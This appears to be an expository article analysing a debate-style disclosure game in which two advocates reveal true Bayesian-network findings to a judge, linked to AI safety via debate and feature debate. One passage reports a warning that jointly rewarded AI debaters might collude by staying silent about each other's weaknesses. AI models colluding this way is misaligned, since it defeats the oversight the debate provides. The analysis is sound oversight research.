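# Two opposing advocates taking turns to reveal true findings from a Bayesian network

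## What is the game, and what would it mean for competition to cancel selective evidence?

Selective evidence is true evidence that someone with a stake in the conclusion has picked from a larger body. For example, a litigant chooses which exhibits to file, and a lobby chooses which studies to circulate. The record can mislead even if every item in it is genuine. The traditional remedy is to let the other side pick too, in the hope that each side will present what the other leaves out.

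Economists have studied for decades whether competition between advocates cancels the effect of selective evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition does not generally bring out all the relevant information when the decision-maker is unsophisticated, but that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or remove the need for sophistication. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that mistakes the litigants' selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support if both litigants choose to produce evidence.

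Having two opposing advocates does not guarantee that their selective evidence cancels out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives a small example. In a large population of observations, one in five equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the mean is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows 4s. If the display ends up with as many 9s as 4s, a reader who averages it gets 6.5, because the display hides how rare 9s are in the population.

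Cao and Sun give each advocate a separate pool of observations, and their reader takes averages. In the game described below, the two advocates share one set of facts, and a judge updates on a Bayesian network by the rules of probability. We can therefore calculate exactly what the judge ends up believing and what the judge would have believed after seeing all the facts.

### A network with two faults

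A Bayesian network is a graph of variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and the first is called a parent of the second. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables together gives one joint probability distribution over all the variables.

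Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, build such a network for a murder case. One variable represents whether the defendant was the killer or only a witness. Arrows run from it to four items of evidence, one of which is that a local resident saw nobody else near the scene. They give this item probability 0.9 if the defendant is the killer and 0.1 if he is a witness. Entering this item alone raises the probability of guilt from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.9.

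A smaller network is enough to show what selection can do. An instrument has two components, and each independently develops a fault with probability 0.1. One fault makes the instrument's reading wrong, but two faults cancel and leave it right. The hypothesis, H, is that the reading is wrong, so H is true when exactly one fault has occurred. The network has three variables, with an arrow from each fault to H.

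Suppose both faults occurred. A *finding* is the true observed value of one variable, so the two findings here are that the first fault occurred and that the second fault occurred. The judge knows the network and its tables but neither finding, and so faces four possibilities: no fault (probability 0.81), only the first (0.09), only the second (0.09), and both (0.01). The judge conditions on a finding by striking out the possibilities it excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The posterior is the probability of H given what the judge has learned.

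| Revealed to the judge | Possibilities left | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
| One fault | that fault alone (0.09), or both (0.01) | 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9 |
| Both faults | both (0.01) | 0 |

The last row gives the *full-evidence posterior*, the probability of H given every finding. It is 0 because the reading is right. But the first finding moves the judge's belief in the wrong direction, from 0.18 to 0.9, before the second brings it back down.

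An advocate with no opponent can leave the judge at 0.18 by staying silent, at 0.9 by revealing one fault, or at 0 by revealing both. An advocate who wants the judge to distrust the instrument will reveal one fault and stop, which leaves the judge off by 0.9 even though the finding was true. An advocate who wants the judge to trust the instrument should reveal both faults. If the rules allow only one finding, however, that advocate does better to stay silent, because revealing one fault would move the judge from 0.18 to 0.9.

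### The rules with two advocates

Two advocates take turns. *Pro* wants the final probability of H to be high, and *Con* wants it to be low. Both know all the findings, and each knows that the other does. On each turn, an advocate either reveals one hidden finding or passes, which means revealing nothing or only something irrelevant to H. Neither can lie. Each advocate has a *budget*, the maximum number of findings they may reveal. In the basic version, the number of turns each advocate gets equals their budget, and a pass uses up a turn. After the last turn, the judge reports the probability of H given the revealed findings.

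The judge in this basic version is *naive*: it conditions correctly on each revealed finding but ignores that an interested party selected it. A *selection-aware* judge also draws inferences from what the advocates chose to reveal and what they left out. Suppose that Pro, playing alone and allowed two findings, reveals the first fault and then nothing more. If the second component were sound, Pro would have revealed that too and raised the belief to 1. A selection-aware judge who knows what Pro wants therefore concludes that the second fault occurred and ends at 0, while the naive judge stays at 0.9.

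With a naive judge, the final belief depends only on which findings came out and not on the order in which they came. Order still affects play, because each advocate chooses in the light of what is already on the table and what the other may do next. Write *e*ᵢ for the finding revealed at a turn (or for nothing, if the advocate passes), and suppose that each side has N turns. If Pro starts, the final belief under the best play on both sides is

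$$V_{\text{Pro first}} = \max_{i_1}\,\min_{i_2}\,\cdots\,\max_{i_{2N-1}}\,\min_{i_{2N}}\; P(H \mid e_{i_1},\ldots,e_{i_{2N}})$$

and if Con starts it is

$$V_{\text{Con first}} = \min_{i_1}\,\max_{i_2}\,\cdots\,\min_{i_{2N-1}}\,\max_{i_{2N}}\; P(H \mid e_{i_1},\ldots,e_{i_{2N}}).$$

These are the two *game values*. If each advocate has one turn and Pro starts, Con answers any opening with the reply that leaves the belief lowest, so Pro picks the opening for which this lowest belief is highest. Longer games repeat the calculation backwards from the last turn. Since the advocates hide nothing from each other and one side's gain is the other's loss, each starting order has exactly one value, though the two values may differ.

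### Where the model comes from

The game descends from a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two systems to argue against each other. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who wins. The statements can be of any kind, including attacks on what the opponent has just said. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That claim does not cover games in which both sides say only true things and choose them with care. The paper reports one trial of this narrower kind, in which the debaters revealed true pixels of a hidden image.

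In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turned the narrow version into a mathematical model called feature debate. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the judge knows the probability distribution from which the world was drawn. The question is the value of some quantity *f*, which depends on the features and also lies between 0 and 1. Two debaters see the whole world and commit to answers simultaneously. A random draw decides who argues first, and they then take turns revealing the value of one unrevealed feature. The judge has patience for N turns from each debater, and then computes the expected value of *f* given the 2N revealed features.

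Each debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that belief. If one answers 0.8, the other answers 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first debater receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the second loses as much. A higher final belief can never hurt the debater with the higher answer, and a lower one can never hurt the opponent, so once both have answered, the first is effectively Pro and the second Con. Feature debate has no explicit pass, but a debater who would rather say nothing can name a feature that is irrelevant to the question.

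Kovařík and Carey also explain why they leave lying out. Their judge, who is naive in the sense defined above, can check one feature per debate. If an opponent can point out a false value and the judge can test and penalise it, a debater gains nothing by lying. This check can't catch omissions, because they contain no false value to point out.

Kovařík and Carey included Bayesian networks in their list of possible improvements. They wanted debaters to be able to make larger claims, such as that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and to be held to them afterwards. They suggested treating a world as an assignment of values to the nodes of a network. A question would be about one node, arguments would be claims about other nodes, and the arrows would represent how the claims bear on each other. They found the idea intuitive and well suited to analysis, but doubted its use in practice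 because Bayesian networks take a lot of computation and are hard to obtain.

The disclosure game takes only part of this suggestion. It keeps the network and the true claims about nodes, but drops the larger claims that an opponent might challenge. This makes it a modest extension of feature debate. Any game on a finite network in which both sides have the same number of turns is already a feature debate with the sides fixed in advance. Let *f* be the probability of H given every finding, and add some irrelevant features that a side can reveal in order to pass. The judge's expected value of *f*, given the revealed findings, is then the probability of H given those findings. The theorems about final beliefs in feature debate therefore carry over. The network's important addition is a picture of which findings depend on which.

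### What counts as success

Competition cancels selective evidence, in the sense that matters here, when the game value lies close to the full-evidence posterior. Kovařík and Carey measure the failure in a given world by whichever of the two game values lies further from the right answer:

$$\text{error} = \max\big\{\,|V_{\text{Pro first}} - P(H \mid \text{all findings})|,\;\; |V_{\text{Con first}} - P(H \mid \text{all findings})|\,\big\}.$$

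An error of 0 means that the judge ends exactly where someone who had seen everything would end, whoever starts.

One can require the judge's error to be small in every world or only on average, and the choice matters. Consider the faulty instrument again, with Pro alone and free to reveal both components' states. If both components are sound (probability 0.81), Pro says nothing and the judge stays at 0.18, when the right answer is 0. If exactly one is faulty, Pro reveals everything and the judge is right. If both are faulty (probability 0.01), Pro reveals one fault and the judge is off by 0.9. The average error is 0.81 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.15. A judge who heard nothing would be off by about 0.30 on average. So even a wholly one-sided advocate about halves the judge's average error, despite causing an error of 0.9 in the rare world where both components are faulty.

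Researchers often apply a weaker test, asking only whether a second advocate improves on the judge's starting belief or on the result with a single advocate. Suppose a debate about the doubly faulty instrument left the judge at 0.18. That would be much better than the 0.9 that Pro alone produces, but it would be no change from the starting belief, and the judge would still be 0.18 away from the full-evidence posterior.

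*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes a comparison of this lower kind, testing whether debate helps a weak judge identify correct answers more accurately than a single adviser or the answer alone does. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, likewise compares one agent with several before a judge who neglects selection, and measures how often the judge picks the correct answer. In one of his cases there are two possible answers, the agents slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, and evidence for the truth is slightly stronger. The agents then all give the correct answer if their number is even and the wrong one if it is odd. A gain over a single adviser does not measure how much both sides left unsaid. Sornwanee's model has no fixed set of findings that agents could leave out, since an agent can always produce more evidence for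 whatever it claims.

The full-evidence posterior can also differ from the truth about H. The two coincide for the instrument, because the two findings settle the matter, but they may not in the murder case. On the figures that Mortera and Thompson assign, the four items of evidence together put the probability of guilt at about 0.97, and would do so even for an innocent man if all four happened to be true of him. A debate that left the judge at 0.97 would have cancelled selection perfectly. Any remaining error would come from the evidence itself, and no rule about who may reveal what could remove it.

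## If both sides can reveal everything, does the judge end up where all the evidence points?

Yes, the game value equals the full-evidence posterior if each advocate's budget is at least as large as the number of findings. This holds for any network, whichever advocate goes first.

Write *p*\* for the full-evidence posterior. Suppose Pro follows a simple plan: on each turn, reveal any finding that is still hidden, and pass once none is left. Con cannot block the plan, because no move in the game hides a finding again, and any finding that Con reveals merely shortens Pro's list. By the end the judge has every finding and believes *p*\*. The plan may not be Pro's best, but Pro's best play can't do worse, so the game value is at least *p*\*. Con can follow the same plan, so the game value is also at most *p*\*. Therefore

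$$p^{*} \;\le\; V_{\text{Pro first}} \;\le\; p^{*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^{*} \;\le\; V_{\text{Con first}} \;\le\; p^{*},$$

and the judge's error is 0 in every world, not just on average.

The plan takes no skill, because an advocate can follow it without forecasting the opponent's moves or calculating how the judge will respond to any particular finding. Kovařík and Carey expect a stronger debater to sometimes beat a weaker one even from the worse position, and they suggest modelling the difference in strength by giving two copies of one debating algorithm unequal amounts of computation. With a full budget, though, the weaker advocate can ignore the opponent and still secure *p*\*.

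The published form of the result is Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9. In a feature debate where each side has N turns and the question depends on at most N features, every optimal answer is the true one. Their proof is the argument above plus a step showing that the debaters' best opening answers are exactly those between the two game values. Here both game values equal the truth, so the only optimal answer is the true one. The condition on N is tight, because with N + 1 relevant features the error can reach 1, the largest possible.

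### How many findings are enough

Proposition 9 counts only the features on which the answer depends, and in a network these can be far fewer than the findings. A *screening set* is a set of findings which, once revealed, make all other findings irrelevant to H. In symbols, S is a screening set if

$$P(H \mid S, T) = P(H \mid S) \quad\text{for every set } T \text{ of other findings.}$$

The judge believes *p*\* as soon as S is revealed, which follows from taking T to be all the other findings. Taking T to be any other set of findings shows that no later disclosure can change that belief. So each side needs only enough budget to reveal a screening set.

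Suppose a hundred instruments measure the same quantity, which is either high or low. H has a starting probability of 0.5, and the quantity is high with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Each instrument reads correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others given the quantity. The findings are the hundred readings and the quantity itself. In this example the quantity is high, and twenty instruments wrongly read low. If Con opens with one of the wrong readings, the judge's belief in H falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. Pro then reveals the quantity, and the belief rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Con's other nineteen wrong readings can't change this, because the readings bear on H only through the quantity. A budget of one finding each is therefore enough to bring the judge to the belief that all 101 findings support. If nobody had observed the quantity directly,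 each reading would carry some information of its own, and the smallest screening set would contain all hundred.

The arrows of a network often show a screening set. The parents of H, its children and those children's other parents form one whenever all of them are among the findings. This set consists of both faults for the instrument with two possible faults, and of all four items of evidence in the previous section's murder network.

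Checking findings one at a time can miss a screening set. If each fault occurred with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, revealing either component's state alone would leave the judge's probability for H at 0.5, so each finding would look irrelevant, but the two together would still settle H.

Advocates can sometimes manage with even fewer findings, because they know the actual values. Let H be the hypothesis that at least one of ten seals leaks. If a seal leaks, revealing that one finding proves H. If none leaks, and the seals fail independently, the judge needs all ten findings to be certain that H is false. Someone who sets the budget before knowing whether any seal leaks must therefore allow for ten.

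### When only one side has enough

The two halves of the proof are separate, so if Pro can reveal a screening set and Con cannot, the game value is at least *p*\* but may be much higher.

In the example of the doubly faulty instrument, *p*\* is 0. Suppose Pro has two turns and Con has one, and they alternate, with Pro taking any turn left over at the end. If Pro starts, Pro passes. If Con then reveals a fault, Pro passes again, and if Con passes, Pro reveals a fault. Either way, the judge ends at 0.9. The outcome is the same if Con starts. Pro's ample budget guarantees only that the judge's belief will not fall below 0, which is true of any probability. If the budgets are swapped, Con can reveal both faults, so the judge ends at 0.

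If only one side can reveal everything, the result can still be informative to someone who knows which side that is. If Pro could have revealed everything and played well, but the judge still ended at 0.1, then the full-evidence posterior is at most 0.1. A court might even want this imbalance. If only the defence can present everything, the judge's belief in guilt will not exceed what all the evidence supports, though it may be much lower.

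### Does each side know everything, and is disclosure free?

The proof requires each advocate to know a screening set on their own, so it isn't enough for every finding to be known to at least one of them. Suppose Pro knows of both faults, Con knows only of the first, and both have turns to spare. If Con reveals the first fault, Pro stays silent, and if Con stays silent, Pro reveals it. The judge ends at 0.9 either way, and a larger budget would not help Con. Kovařík and Carey list imperfectly informed debaters among the natural extensions of their model, and think they are especially relevant to questions about human preferences.

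*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives an economic model in which the two sides hold different evidence. Each sender may or may not receive a signal about a yes-or-no state, and can disclose the signal or pretend to have none. The signals are independent given the state. The decision-maker is selection-aware but can't tell concealment from ignorance. When disclosure is free, each sender discloses exactly the signals it would disclose if it were alone. The decision-maker combines the belief produced by one sender's message with whatever message the other sends, so each sender makes the belief from its own message as favourable as possible. A second sender still helps the decision-maker by contributing its own evidence, but it doesn't make the first disclose more.

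Costs weaken the guarantee in a different way. In the disclosure game, suppose that each revelation costs an advocate *c*, measured in units of the judge's belief, and that the smallest screening set has *k* findings. Pro can still secure a payoff of at least *p*\* − *kc* by revealing the set, and so will never settle for a belief below that. The same reasoning for Con gives

$$p^{*} - kc \;\le\; \text{final belief} \;\le\; p^{*} + kc.$$

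With *c* = 0.1, revealing both faults costs Con 0.2, which is more than Con would gain by moving the judge from 0.18 to 0. If Pro starts and each side has two turns, both stay silent and the error is 0.18, just under the bound of 0.2. Small costs therefore add little error when the screening set is small, but their effect adds up when it is large. Froeb and Kobayashi's result requires both litigants to produce evidence, which is not guaranteed because production is costly in their model.

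When the senders hold separate signals, costs can do more harm than this bound suggests. Kartik and colleagues found that with a disclosure cost, each sender discloses less when the other is expected to disclose more, even if the two have opposite aims. Suppose a sender's signal is only just worth the cost of disclosing. If the sender stays silent, the decision-maker's belief is less favourable than the sender's own. But the sender expects the rival's message to move that belief, on average, towards the sender's own. This makes silence less damaging, so the sender stays silent and saves the cost. The decision-maker can end up worse off with two opposed senders than with one, and can even be harmed by a cut in the disclosure cost.

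A penalty for concealment, such as a fine for hiding safety data, reverses the effect. Each sender then discloses more when the other does, and a second sender always helps. This gives debate designers a reason to penalise withholding as well as make disclosure easy.

### How opposed must the advocates be?

If both advocates want the judge's belief to be high, neither will reveal the second fault, and nor will a third advocate who wants the same. Kovařík and Carey warn of a subtler form of this problem. If both debaters earn a reward when both answers look good, each may keep quiet about the weaknesses in the other's answer in exchange for the other doing the same.

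The proof works even if the advocates' interests are not exactly opposed, as long as, for every final belief other than *p*\*, at least one advocate prefers *p*\*. That advocate can then force *p*\*. Pro and Con meet this condition however strongly each cares about the outcome. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) state a similar result for two parties who take turns choosing how much an audience will learn. In their setting, full disclosure is an equilibrium outcome whenever no other outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.

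The condition fails if the judge only names a winner. Suppose Pro wins whenever the final belief is above 0.5, and *p*\* is 0.6. Pro can secure a win by revealing everything. Con loses whether the final belief is 0.6 or 0.95, so Con has no reason to reveal findings that would correct an inflated belief. The right side wins, but the judge may be far too confident in the verdict.

In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) reach a similar guarantee about decisions for senders who are only partly opposed. The state is a number, and the receiver wants to take an action when it is positive. One sender wants the action when the state is above some negative threshold, and the other only when it is above some positive threshold, so all three agree when the state is extreme. Each sender can disclose any set of states that contains the true one, including the true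 state alone. When the state is positive, the receiver and the first sender both want the action, so that sender can prove the state and get it. When the state is negative, the second sender can do the same to prevent the action. The receiver therefore acts correctly in every equilibrium, except possibly at the point of indifference. With the first sender alone, mistakes can occur only when that sender wants the action and the receiver does not.

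Sanesi and Vaccari's main model lets senders lie but penalizes larger lies more. In the equilibrium they study, both senders report truthfully outside a middle interval of states. All the mistakes occur inside that interval, where the receiver and one sender disagree with the other sender. A second sender limits the damage but can also cause mistakes that would not occur with a lone sender. The disclosure game's guarantee that the judge ends up where all the evidence points therefore depends on the ban on lying as well as on the senders' opposed aims.

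### Choosing before the facts are known, and taking information away

Much of the economic theory of competing persuaders assumes that senders, unlike Pro and Con, choose what to investigate before anyone knows the result. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) models two or more senders who simultaneously commit to experiments whose results are independent given the state. The receiver sees every experiment and its result. The senders' payoffs depend on the receiver's final belief and always sum to zero.

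Any sender can choose an experiment that reveals the state, so no sender accepts a worse outcome than full revelation would give. This usually leads to full revelation. Suppose two lobbyists, one for a bill and one against it, are trying to persuade a politician who will pass it only if she is at least 60% sure that a threat is real. If the opponent commissions a study that sometimes leaves the politician in doubt, the supporter can commission another that always detects a real threat but occasionally gives a false alarm. If a positive result is strong enough to raise every doubtful belief above 60%, the bill passes whenever the threat is real and sometimes when it is not. The opponent would have done better by revealing the state, because the bill would then have passed only if the threat was real.

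With two possible states, Ravindran and Cui prove that the receiver learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if the senders' payoffs are nonlinear in her belief. With more than two states, this condition must hold for at least one sender for each pair of states.

Pro's and Con's payoffs are linear, so they fall under the theorem's exception. Before anyone looks at the instrument, full revelation would put the judge's belief at 1 with probability 0.18 and at 0 with probability 0.82. The average is 0.18, the same as under silence. An advocate who had to commit to an experiment at that stage, and cared only about the average belief, would be indifferent between experiments, so silence on both sides would be an equilibrium. Once the advocates have seen two faults, Con prefers a belief of 0 to one of 0.18. The disclosure game's guarantee comes from the advocates' knowledge of the findings,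 which the senders in Ravindran and Cui's main model lack.

The guarantee also depends on findings staying revealed. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare a second speaker who can only add information with one who can only blur what the first has disclosed. Both parties commit to their strategies in advance. When their interests are exactly opposed, the first kind of debate has an equilibrium in which the audience learns the state, because either party can force full disclosure. The second kind has an equilibrium in which the audience learns nothing, because either party can force ignorance. Both results hold whichever party speaks first. A judge who forgets or misreads earlier findings would let the advocates do some of this blurring, even if every statement they made was true.

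Full revelation is fairly robust to small departures from opposed aims. Ravindran and Cui show that equilibria come close to full revelation as the senders' interests approach exact opposition, if the limiting payoffs meet their condition. Full revelation is less robust to limits on what the senders can show. A version of the result survives if each sender has only one kind of experiment but can repeat it as often as they like, as in a clinical trial with any number of patients. But if the senders can choose only from a very limited set of experiments, competition can leave the receiver with less information than she would have without it.

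## What happens with limited budgets when the findings are independent pieces of evidence?

If the budget is too small to cover a screening set, relevant findings can stay hidden. How much this matters depends on how the findings combine. The simplest case is when they are independent of one another given H. In such a network, H is the parent of every finding and there are no other arrows. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012) gives the example of three pregnancy tests. Each result depends on whether there is a pregnancy, but for someone who already knows whether there is one, one result doesn't help predict the others.

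### Why weights of evidence add

The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier the findings are if H is true than if it is false. When the findings are independent given H, this factor is a product with one term for each finding:

$$\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}{P(\text{not }H\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(e_1\mid H)}{P(e_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\cdots\times\frac{P(e_n\mid H)}{P(e_n\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

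Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of a finding's term is its *weight of evidence*, *w*, which is positive if the finding favours H and negative if it counts against H. Write ℓ₀ for the logarithm of the starting odds. The log-odds after *n* findings are then

$$\ell_0 + w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n .$$

Good's *Weight of Evidence* recounts that Alan Turing used these factors in wartime codebreaking in 1941 and measured their base-10 logarithms in a unit he called the ban. The weights below use natural logarithms, so a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In Chan and Darwiche's example, the urine test is positive in 73% of pregnancies and in 10.7% of other cases. A positive result therefore has a weight of log(0.73/0.107), or about 1.9. A negative result has a weight of about −1.2, so the two results of one test can differ in strength.

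Because each weight is fixed, a finding that favours Pro does so whenever it is revealed. That isn't true of the instrument with two faults, where the second fault reverses the effect of the first, or of the averaging reader in Cao and Sun's model, where showing a 6 raises an average of 5 but lowers an average of 7. The starting probability doesn't affect the advocates' choices here, because it adds the same amount to every possible total.

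Actual judges may add up the evidence less reliably. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models received independent evidence from a prosecution and a defence, and all of them departed from Bayesian updating even when told to follow it.

### Why turn order makes no difference

Suppose each side has N turns and may pass. Let A be the total weight of the N strongest findings in Pro's favour, and B the total absolute weight of the N strongest in Con's. If a side has fewer than N favourable findings, its total includes all of them.

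Pro can follow a simple plan: on each turn, reveal the strongest hidden finding that favours H, and pass if there is none. After N turns, Pro's N strongest findings are all on the table, even if Con happened to reveal some of them. Con has only N turns, so the findings against H can't add up to more than B. The final log-odds are therefore at least ℓ₀ + A − B. Con's mirror-image plan keeps them from going any higher than that. Nothing in this reasoning depends on who starts, so with either starting order

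$$\text{final log-odds} = \ell_0 + A - B .$$

Kovařík and Carey state this as their Corollary 12. The only optimal opening answer for either debater is therefore the probability that corresponds to this total. Two skilled debaters will so agree from the start, but the answer they agree on may still be wrong.

### One strong finding against ten weak ones

Suppose H has a prior probability of 0.5, so ℓ₀ is 0, and there are eleven findings. One has a weight of +2, about as strong as the positive urine test. The other ten have a weight of −0.5 each, which makes each of them about 1.65 times as likely if H is false as if H is true. Together, the eleven findings give log-odds of 2 − 5 = −3, so the full-evidence posterior is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05.

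Pro reveals the strong finding and then passes for the rest of the game. Con reveals one weak finding on every turn.

| Turns for each side | Final log-odds | Final belief in H | Weight that Con leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 | 0 |

With one turn each, the judge ends up fairly confident of a hypothesis that the evidence as a whole makes very unlikely.

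The last column equals the judge's error in log-odds, because Pro presents all of its findings. In general, the full-evidence log-odds exceed the final log-odds by the total strength (weight without its sign) of the findings Pro had no turns to present, minus the total strength of those Con had no turns to present. The error depends only on this difference. If each side had twenty findings of strength 0.5 and only one turn, each would leave out a total strength of 9.5, and the judge would still be exactly right.

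For the same reason, a larger budget can move the judge further from the full-evidence posterior. Suppose Pro has findings of strength 2 and 1, while Con has findings of strength 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sides total 3, so the full-evidence posterior equals the starting probability of 0.5. With one turn each, the judge stays at 0.5. With two turns each, Pro reveals all its evidence but Con reveals only 2.5 of its 3, so the judge's belief rises to 0.62. With a third turn, Con reveals its last finding and the belief returns to 0.5.

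The error is sure to fall to zero once each side has enough turns to present all the findings in its favour. In the main example, this takes ten turns each, rather than the eleven that the general guarantee requires. With a hundred findings split evenly between the sides, it would take fifty turns each instead of a hundred.

### Equal budgets favour concentrated evidence

Con's evidence has two and a half times the total weight of Pro's, but Con needs ten turns to present it and Pro needs only one. An equal limit on turns favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in fewer findings.

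A human judge may put Con at a further disadvantage, because each of Con's findings is only about twice as strong as the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. Good puts that minimum at about a tenth of a ban, or 0.23 in natural logarithms.

Good also describes a die that is either fair or loaded, where a loaded die gives a six a third of the time. Let H be the hypothesis that the die is loaded, with a starting probability of 0.5. Each six doubles the odds of H, and any other throw multiplies them by 0.8. Suppose someone throws the die sixty times and gets the expected number of sixes, which is ten if the die is fair and twenty if it is loaded. The full-evidence posterior is then about 0.01 for the fair die and 0.99 for the loaded one. Now let each advocate reveal ten throws. Pro reveals ten sixes and Con reveals ten other throws, which together multiply the odds by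 about 110, so the judge ends at 0.99 in both cases.

A theorem of Turing's, which Good reports, helps explain why misleading evidence can take this concentrated form. On average, a finding multiplies the odds of a false hypothesis by exactly 1. A finding that multiplies those odds by 7.4, as a weight of 2 does, can therefore have a probability of at most 1/7.4, or about 14%. Strong misleading findings must be rare, but a small budget lets an advocate present one while the opponent can't reveal enough other findings to show how rare it is.

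Cao and Sun's remedy is to tie exposure to individual observations. In their example of rare 9s and common 4s, the reader's average was too high because each advocate could fill an equal share of the display with chosen items. Suppose instead that each observation has its own small share, which lapses if the owner withholds it. One advocate still shows only 9s and the other only 4s, but in a large population the display now contains one 9 for every four 4s, so the average is the correct 5.

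Equal exposure under this rule gives the right answer when both advocates draw on the same kind of evidence. When they don't, the advocate whose observations deviate further, on average, in the favourable direction needs less than half the exposure. The institution has to fix the shares before it knows the facts, and there may be no single division that suits every case. A debate designer has the same problem. One turn for Pro and ten for Con would settle the main example correctly, but only someone who knew how the evidence was distributed could choose those numbers. Letting Con state the total weight of all ten findings in one turn would avoid the problem if the judge could trust the total.

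### What happens if nobody may pass

Much of the error arises because Pro can pass. Suppose instead that each advocate must reveal a hidden finding every turn. With five turns each, Pro reveals the strong finding and then four findings against its own case, while Con reveals five more. The final log-odds are 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so the belief falls to about 0.08, compared with 0.38 when Pro could pass. Under this rule, three turns each are enough to reach 0.38, and six turns each are enough to reveal every finding.

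The formula for the final log-odds still holds if there are at least 2N findings, except that A and B now cover exactly N findings each. A is the total weight of the N findings most favourable to Pro, even if some of those weights are negative. Turn order still makes no difference, by the same proof.

In this model, a ban on passing never increases the error. If both sides have at least N favourable findings, neither wants to pass and the ban changes nothing. If only Pro runs out of favourable findings, every finding that would have stayed hidden favours Con, so the ones Pro has to reveal bring the judge closer to the full-evidence posterior. If both sides run out, the judge sees every finding with or without the ban.

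However, the ban is easy to evade. With four irrelevant findings, Pro could use up the four awkward turns, and four findings with a weight of 0.01 would work almost as well. To enforce the ban, a judge would have to reject findings that make little or no difference.

### Stopping early

Although the plans above have each side reveal its strongest findings first, the final belief depends only on which findings come out. Suppose, though, that both sides do keep to this order and may pass. The judge can then infer from each turn how strong the later ones can be. If Con's latest finding had strength 0.5, no later finding from Con can be stronger. Let *s*_Pro and *s*_Con be the strengths of the two sides' latest findings after *n* of the N rounds, and let ℓ be the log-odds at that point. Then

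$$\ell-(N-n)\,s_{\text{Con}}\;\le\;\text{final log-odds}\;\le\;\ell+(N-n)\,s_{\text{Pro}} .$$

A pass counts as strength 0, because an advocate who keeps to the order passes only when no favourable finding is left.

Kovařík and Carey use such limits to end a debate early. Their judge can stop, without changing the winner, once the losing debater can no longer move the belief past the midpoint between the two initial answers. In the main example, suppose each side has ten turns and the judge will accept H only if the belief ends above 0.5. After one round the log-odds are 1.5. As far as the judge knows, Pro could still have nine findings of strength 2, so the final log-odds could be anywhere from −3 to 19.5. When Pro passes in the second round, the upper limit drops to 1. After four rounds the log-odds are 0 and Pro cannot raise them, so the judge can reject H and skip the last six rounds.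 The verdict is right but the probability is poor, because the judge stops with a belief of 0.5, which would have fallen to 0.05 in the remaining rounds.

*Shortening the Current Opioid Misuse Measure via computer-based testing* applies the same idea to a questionnaire. If a total score of 9 or more flags a respondent, a computer can stop asking questions once the running total reaches 9. This works for any order of questions because later answers can't lower the total. A debate judge, however, needs to assume that the strongest findings come first, because later findings can move the judge's belief in either direction.

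A judge might also stop when a reversal is merely unlikely. *On Robust Trimming of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes the *same-decision probability*, the probability that a decision would stay the same after further variables are observed. This measure is risky in a debate because it ignores the fact that the advocates chose which findings to leave hidden. After they have revealed twenty throws of the fair die, the judge's belief that it is loaded is 0.99. Under the judge's model, the probability that this belief would stay above 0.5 after the other forty throws is more than 99%. In fact, none of the forty is a six, and seeing them would lower the belief to 0.01.

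Many people expect advocates to lead with their best evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), two contestants each revealed one of five hidden sticks to a judge, who had to decide whether the sticks' average length was above or below five inches. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the strongest stick first. When these participants acted as judges, a first stick that only weakly supported a contestant's case moved their beliefs away from that case. The other participants showed no such effect. The stopping rule relies on a similar inference from weak evidence, but uses it only to bound what may still be revealed, without changing the current belief.

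Early stopping gives the advocates the reason they need to keep to the order. If a losing advocate saves a strong finding for later, the judge may end the debate before the advocate can reveal it.

### How far off the final belief can still be

The same reasoning limits the error that remains after the last turn. Suppose the judge knows that there are at most K relevant findings, and let *s* be the strength of the stronger of the two sides' last findings. At most K − 2N findings are still hidden, and none is stronger than *s*, so Kovařík and Carey conclude that the full-evidence log-odds lie within *s*(K − 2N) of the final log-odds.

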